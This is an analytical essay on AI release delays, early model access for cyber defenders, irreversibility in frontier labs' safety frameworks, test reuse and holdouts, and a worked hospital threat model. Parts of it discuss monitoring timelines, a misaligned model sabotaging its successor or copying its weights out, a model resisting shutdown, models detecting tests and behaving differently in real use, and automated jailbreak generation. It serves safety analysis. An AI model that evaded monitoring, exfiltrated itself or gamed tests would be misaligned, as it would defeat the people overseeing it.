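A developer can wait without falling behind only while it has a lead, and waiting shrinks that lead. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If a company with a three-month lead stops for six weeks while its rivals continue, it loses half its lead. After a second such delay, it is level with them and can no longer decide on its own when the most advanced model appears.

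The company could save its lead for a more dangerous moment, much as the owner of a secret exploit waits for a crisis. Six weeks of research may achieve more later, when researchers can study a more dangerous model with help from better AI systems. But a rival may catch up while the company waits. If the lead is unlikely to last another year, the company loses little by using it now.

A company gives up less by delaying if its competitors delay too. If all the leading companies stop for six weeks, none of them loses ground to another. Johnson reports that Amodei hopes to encourage other companies to support a wider slowdown. Companies can also get better at delaying, and Lifland considers Anthropic's 14-day wait good practice for longer ones. But if a company stops repeatedly and has nothing to show for it, its investors and staff may be less willing to accept the next delay.

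A delay uses up time, but the work people do during it can last. Better security for a model's weights will still protect them after training resumes, as long as nobody weakens it later. The most valuable use of a short delay is therefore usually work that will stay useful after the delay ends.

### A head start for defenders

Giving defenders a model first delays access for everyone else while the defenders use it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced this early access for Claude Mythos Preview. It warned that abilities like the model's would soon spread, possibly to people who would not use them safely, so the head start was temporary from the beginning.

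It was also shorter for some defenders than for others. About 50 organisations took part at first, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more on 2 June, eight weeks later. The first group had about five months before anyone could download GLM-5.3, and the second had about three. An organisation that fixes 30% of its remaining flaws each month would have about twice as many left after three months as after five. In October Anthropic moved the project's members into a larger programme, in which security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access.

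Project Glasswing is an example of *differential access*, the proposal that AI developers should give defenders an advantage over attackers. A developer would open models with low-risk abilities to everyone, offer more dangerous ones to defenders it has vetted, and limit the most dangerous to a select few. The proposal favours organisations that can keep the model safe and whose work protects many others, such as a company whose software runs in thousands of hospitals. Supporters have suggested a standard 90-day period in which the makers of major software could search their own code first.

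*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), a study of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities, provides the best evidence that a head start works. After the launch of Project Glasswing, the technology companies with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, compared with Chinese and Russian companies without access. They fixed reported flaws as quickly as before, so the extra discoveries did not create a backlog.

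The share of these companies' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds because many more flaws were disclosed, while the number exploited did not change. Mosk found no evidence that attackers exploited the additional flaws. The companies therefore fixed many flaws without giving attackers new opportunities, though the study can't show how many of those flaws attackers would otherwise have found later.

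Organisations that don't get a head start may end up worse off than their competitors, and so may the people who use their products. Mosk found that software security was unequal between companies in different countries. But companies without access got some of the benefit. Outside researchers, who earn money by reporting flaws, found about half as many in the code of companies with access and turned to other companies' code instead.

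A head start can also fail because defenders don't use it. A small water company may need weeks to find someone who can run the model, and then has to test each repair before installing it. If it spends the first two months of a 90-day period getting ready, it has one month left for repairs. Giving such an organisation a ready-made service, or paying someone to do the work, may protect it better than giving it the model earlier.

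### What waiting costs

Some people who would benefit from AI cannot wait for it. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If that is right, even a short delay will lead to deaths that AI would have prevented, and those deaths cannot be reversed.

The risk of extinction can still justify a delay that does great harm. Suppose a one-year delay postponed treatments that would have saved eight million people. Counting only the eight billion people alive today, the delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 0.1 percentage points. But nobody can measure such a small change in that chance, and a badly planned delay could raise it. For smaller dangers, the benefits lost by waiting may well outweigh the harm avoided.

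A developer's own losses are easier to measure, and they may be smaller than they seem. According to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), the company's shares jumped on news of the six-week delay, so investors evidently did not think it would do the company much harm. They might react differently to a two-year delay, and a share price doesn't include what patients or other users lose.

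Rivals who don't wait are a more serious obstacle. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls it "both infeasible and undesirable" to stop or pause AI development altogether, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most advanced AI first. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post gives an example in which things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly but only a 60% chance if a competitor does, which makes it a bad bet for Anthropic to stop alone.

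The answer changes if stopping might persuade the others to stop too. Suppose a slowdown by everyone would raise the chance of a good outcome to 95%. Anthropic should then stop if there is more than a 57% chance that the others will follow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also objects that Anthropic speeds up the race by taking part, because its progress encourages competitors to hurry. In that case, the 60% is partly a result of Anthropic's own choices.

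Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so it probably requires an international agreement. The AI Futures Project therefore wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume, but only as fast as it needed to stay ahead. American companies can end such a pause whenever they like, but they may not be able to regain the lead they lost during the talks, which limits how long they can keep trying for an agreement.

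## How should a threat model take account of what lasts and what is spent?

Regulators and AI companies already use irreversibility to decide which dangers to prepare for. Some treat it as one of several signs of a serious risk, while others make it part of a condition that triggers specific precautions.

### Irreversibility in current rules

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way for developers of the most advanced models to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. A developer has to assess a fixed list of risks and then look for others that its model could create. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the factors it must consider include whether the damage would be difficult or impossible to reverse, and whether it could happen too quickly for countermeasures.

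Irreversibility can therefore draw attention to a risk missing from the fixed list. But this factor does not specify who would have to reverse the damage or how soon. A hospital may restore its computers within a week, which is too late for a patient who needed surgery on the first day.

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks a dangerous ability most closely only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Irreversible harm meets the last criterion, but so does sudden harm that people could repair later.

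OpenAI sets up to two thresholds for each ability it tracks. At the lower one, "High", it generally requires safeguards before release. At the higher one, "Critical", it also requires them during development, and promises to halt further development until it has specified which safeguards are required.

An irreversible danger can still be left off OpenAI's tracked list if it fails another criterion. A model that copies itself to other computers and resists shutdown might be impossible to recall, but OpenAI put this ability in a lower category for further research because the threat model was not yet mature. It moved AI self-improvement to the tracked list, partly because the risk is "potentially irremediable".

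The framework also describes new kinds of cyberattack, such as those using new zero-days, as especially serious because they are "unpredictable and scarce". Scarcity also helps defenders, since an attacker with few zero-days has to choose targets carefully. A model at the Critical threshold could end that scarcity by finding new zero-days in many well-protected systems without human help. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach this threshold.

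OpenAI had announced two weeks earlier that it was rewriting the framework, after another unreleased model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026)). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes new monitoring that is meant to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

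The deadline for responding to an irreversible action has to be shorter than the time the action takes. A response within an hour is soon enough to stop a theft of model weights that takes 23 days, but may be too late to stop one that takes 33 minutes.

One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers AI systems whose sabotage could plausibly cause "irreversibly and substantially higher odds" of a later global catastrophe. For instance, an AI that helps train its successor might secretly give it dangerous goals. Anthropic recommends that developers of such systems make a strong argument that such sabotage will not happen.

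The policy adds that irreversible sabotage would "generally mean unnoticed" sabotage. This makes sense for a hidden change to training data, which the developer can remove after finding it. It does not fit an AI that copies its own weights to an outside computer, because the developer may notice at once and still be unable to get them back.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) separates reversible threats from irreversible ones. For reversible threats, Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would probably make several attempts, so monitoring would catch at least one and staff could respond. If monitoring has a 20% chance of catching each attempt, it has a 99% chance of catching at least one of 20 independent attempts. But if the first attempt could do irreversible harm, the relevant figure is the 20% chance of catching that attempt.

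Anthropic also promises that its protections against chemical and biological misuse will not weaken over time. Keeping that promise requires checking the protections. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier.

Some of Anthropic's restraint depends on its lead over competitors. It promises to delay development as needed to contain catastrophic risk if it is clearly ahead with a highly capable model. The promise ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, even if the danger remains.

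Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) centres on levels of ability at which a model could pose severe risks. Google DeepMind (2025) says it addresses risks "in proportion to their severity". How well this approach accounts for irreversibility depends on whether the people judging severity consider how long a harm lasts. An attack that closes ten hospitals for a day may look worse than a leak that lets criminals close one hospital every month for years. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, criticises the framework's reliance on the company's own judgement.

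Measures of size can have the same weakness. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. A model that nobody can withdraw might cause more total harm than that through many incidents that each fall below both thresholds.

### Tests are consumables

A company needs tests to judge whether a model has reached a threshold, and tests become less reliable with use. Suppose a test has 1,000 true-or-false questions and returns only a total score. A student who knows none of the answers hands in 1,000 sheets of random guesses, then reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below 500, so that those sheets also do slightly better than chance. If the student then answers each question by a majority vote of the sheets, the score will be about 79% on this test but still 50% on new questions.

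A developer can do the same thing without meaning to cheat. It tries a change to its model, keeps the change if the test score rises, and tries another. Each score reveals a little about the questions, and after many rounds the model may suit the test better than the task the test is meant to measure.

The damage comes from using earlier scores to choose what to try next. If a developer fixes $k$ versions of a model before seeing any scores, and the test questions are a random sample, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every score is within $\tau$ of the true value, provided the number of questions is

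$$n\ge\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2\tau^2}.$$

The developer needs 738 questions to be 95% sure that one version's score is off by at most five percentage points, and only 2,120 to be equally sure for a thousand versions. This guarantee fails once earlier scores influence later versions. The developer could restore it by using 2,120 fresh questions for each of the thousand versions, or 2.12 million in total.

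A *holdout* is a set of data kept aside for checking results. In *The reusable holdout* (2015), Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced Thresholdout, a method that uses up a holdout more slowly. It compares each version's score on data the developer can see with its score on the hidden holdout. If the two are close, the developer receives only the visible score and learns almost nothing about the holdout. If they differ, the developer receives the hidden score with some random noise added, and a fixed budget falls by one unit. The holdout is used up when the budget reaches zero.

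For a budget of $B$ and a total of $m$ questions put to the holdout, its size has to be roughly proportional to

$$\frac{\sqrt{B}\,\ln m}{\tau^2},$$

leaving out some slowly growing factors. Checks that confirm what the developer already saw cost very little, while checks that expose a misleading result use up the budget. Doubling the size of the holdout allows about four times as many of these.

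Dwork and colleagues tried this on data with random labels, which nobody can predict better than chance. An analyst repeatedly used the holdout to choose 500 promising variables out of 10,000. The ordinary method then reported an accuracy of about 63%, but Thresholdout correctly reported about 50%.

Tests often lose their value through reuse more slowly in practice than they could in theory, because developers are not trying to extract the answers. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues made a new version of an image-recognition test that researchers had reused for years. Scores fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models that had done better on the old test generally did better on the new one too. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop mostly to harder images rather than to reuse.

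### How SWE-bench Verified lost its value

In Axelrod and Iliev's terms, Thresholdout raises a test's Stealth, the chance that it will still work after someone uses it. It doesn't help a test with low Persistence, whose questions leak even if nobody uses it. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 programming tasks from real software projects, had this problem because its tasks and solutions were public and could end up in models' training data.

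Epoch AI recounts in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) that OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Repeated use of the benchmark didn't cause the second fault, but the fault mattered more as scores rose. If the tests for 5% of tasks reject every correct solution except the one the task's author had in mind, a capable programmer may get stuck near 95%. A model that scores higher may have memorised the expected answers.

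A test can also become too easy. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that its most concrete task-based tests had begun to "saturate", according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Replacing a saturated test requires harder questions, whereas new questions of the same difficulty would be enough to replace a leaked one.

### When developers train against safety tests

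If a developer trains a model on the safety tests it has failed, a later pass on those tests is much weaker evidence that the model is safe, because it may have learned to handle only those examples. A failure is still informative, because it shows that the training did not work or that a later change undid it. Developers should therefore keep used tests to check whether the training has lasted, and use fresh ones to judge whether a model is safe enough.

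Fresh tests are especially important when a single failure could do irreversible harm. If a model passes all of 10,000 fresh tests, its developer can be 95% sure that the failure rate on similar requests is below about 0.03%. That still allows up to about 300 failures in a million requests. The calculation would not apply if the developer had already trained the model on those tests.

Developers have good reason to save their best hidden tests for decisions that nobody can reverse, such as publishing a model's weights. A developer who uses these tests every week to guide training may have no reliable ones left when that decision comes. Sam Bowman's plan to retrain models that show warning signs has the same drawback, since each retraining can use up some of the value of the test that detected the signs.

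Developers can replenish their tests. Anthropic built an automated system to look for jailbreaks, aiming for it to get past the company's classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounties between April and September 2026 combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal. Such a system can produce new attacks long after a fixed list is out of date. But if the same system supplies both the training examples and the final test, a model may learn patterns specific to that system's attacks. A developer can reduce this danger by keeping one attacking model out of training, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra.

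Even a fresh test has limits, because its statistical guarantees assume that the questions resemble real use. A model that can detect tests can behave well in all of them and still misbehave in real use.

### Six questions about an asymmetry

Before relying on a claim that one side's gains last or the other side's means run out, a defender should ask:

1. Who cannot undo the result?
2. How long does the result last, and how soon would someone have to undo it to prevent the harm?
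3. Can the side that uses up its means get more?
4. Does the other side notice when someone uses the means?
5. Does the fix survive later changes, and does it reach everyone who needs it?
6. Does a used-up means buy a permanent gain?

OpenAI's word "irremediable" addresses the first question, and Anthropic's "unnoticed" addresses the fourth. A defender also needs answers to the other questions, because each answer can change which defenses are worthwhile.

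Suppose a network of eight hospitals faces criminals who have a stolen copy of an AI model that is good at finding software flaws. They might lock the hospitals' computers and demand a ransom, copy patients' records, or do both.

A threat model should identify who cannot undo the results of an attack. Here, neither the hospitals nor the model's developer can take back the stolen model. The hospitals can restore locked computers from backups, but they cannot retrieve copied records.

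A threat model should state how long each effect lasts and how soon it causes harm. The AI model will become less useful against well-maintained software as defenders get newer models. A patient's diagnosis may stay sensitive for life. An outage lasts only days, but some patients need treatment within hours.

**Can the attackers get more?** The model can look for a new flaw whenever the hospitals fix an old one, and it will keep finding them as long as the hospitals' software has unfixed flaws.

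Hospital staff will notice locked computers immediately, but they may never notice that records were copied. An alarm on the hospitals' network could reveal the break-in. Nobody monitors the model, because the criminals run it on their own computers.

A threat model should account for whether a fix lasts and reaches everyone. Office computers install most patches within a week, but some old scanners cannot be patched, and a technician who resets a machine may accidentally restore a vulnerable version of its software.

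**Does the attacker gain something permanent by using up a limited resource?** The criminals do if they use up a zero-day to copy the records. If they use it to lock computers, the hospitals can recover the machines, but they can't restore the health of a patient harmed by the delay.

### What the hospitals should buy

Now suppose the network has a 20% chance of a break-in each year, and never more than one. Each break-in shuts its computers down for ten days, which costs $2 million a day. In half of break-ins the criminals also copy the records, which costs another $30 million. The average loss is $35 million per break-in, or $7 million a year.

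The network has $1 million to spend on one of four measures:

- Faster patching lowers the chance of a break-in from 20% to 16%. The gain is small because the criminals can find new flaws and the old scanners stay exposed.
- Better backups shorten an outage from ten days to two.
- Moving the records to a separate system lowers the chance that a break-in reaches them from 50% to 10%.
- Night-time monitoring stops 40% of break-ins before they do any harm.

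The table gives the average yearly saving from each measure in millions of dollars, before subtracting its cost. Each row after the first changes one answer, and the best choice is in bold:

| What changes | Patching | Backups | Separate records | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.4 | **3.2** | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| 1. A contractor can already restore the computers in two days | 0.8 | 0 | **2.4** | 1.5 |
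| 2. $16 million of an outage's $20 million cost falls in the first two days | 1.4 | 0.8 | 2.4 | **2.8** |
| 3. The criminals cannot replace lost exploits, so patching lowers the chance of a break-in to 4% | **5.6** | 3.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| 4. Intruders are easier to notice, so monitoring stops 70% of break-ins | 1.4 | 3.2 | 2.4 | **4.9** |
| 5. Patches also reach the old scanners, so patching lowers the chance of a break-in to 10% | **3.5** | 3.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
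| 6. Copied records are unreadable without a key stored elsewhere | 0.8 | **3.2** | 0 | 1.6 |

Backups are the best choice at first because outages are expensive and mostly reversible. They become a poor choice if most of the harm happens before anyone can restore the computers. Patching goes from worst to best if the criminals cannot replace the exploits it removes. If a thief cannot read the records, moving them to a separate system saves nothing.

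The savings overlap, so the network cannot add them up. Backups and monitoring together would save $4.7 million a year, less than the $6 million total of their separate savings. After buying one measure, the network should recalculate the value of the others.

The threat model should also check whether any loss would force the network to close for good. Suppose the network has $40 million in reserve and would have to close if a break-in cost more. It could survive a ten-day outage or the theft of its records, but not both, which would cost $50 million. When patches reach the old scanners, patching saves slightly more than backups on average, but it leaves a 5% chance each year that the network has to close. With backups, a break-in that includes the theft costs $34 million, which the network can survive, so it should buy the backups.
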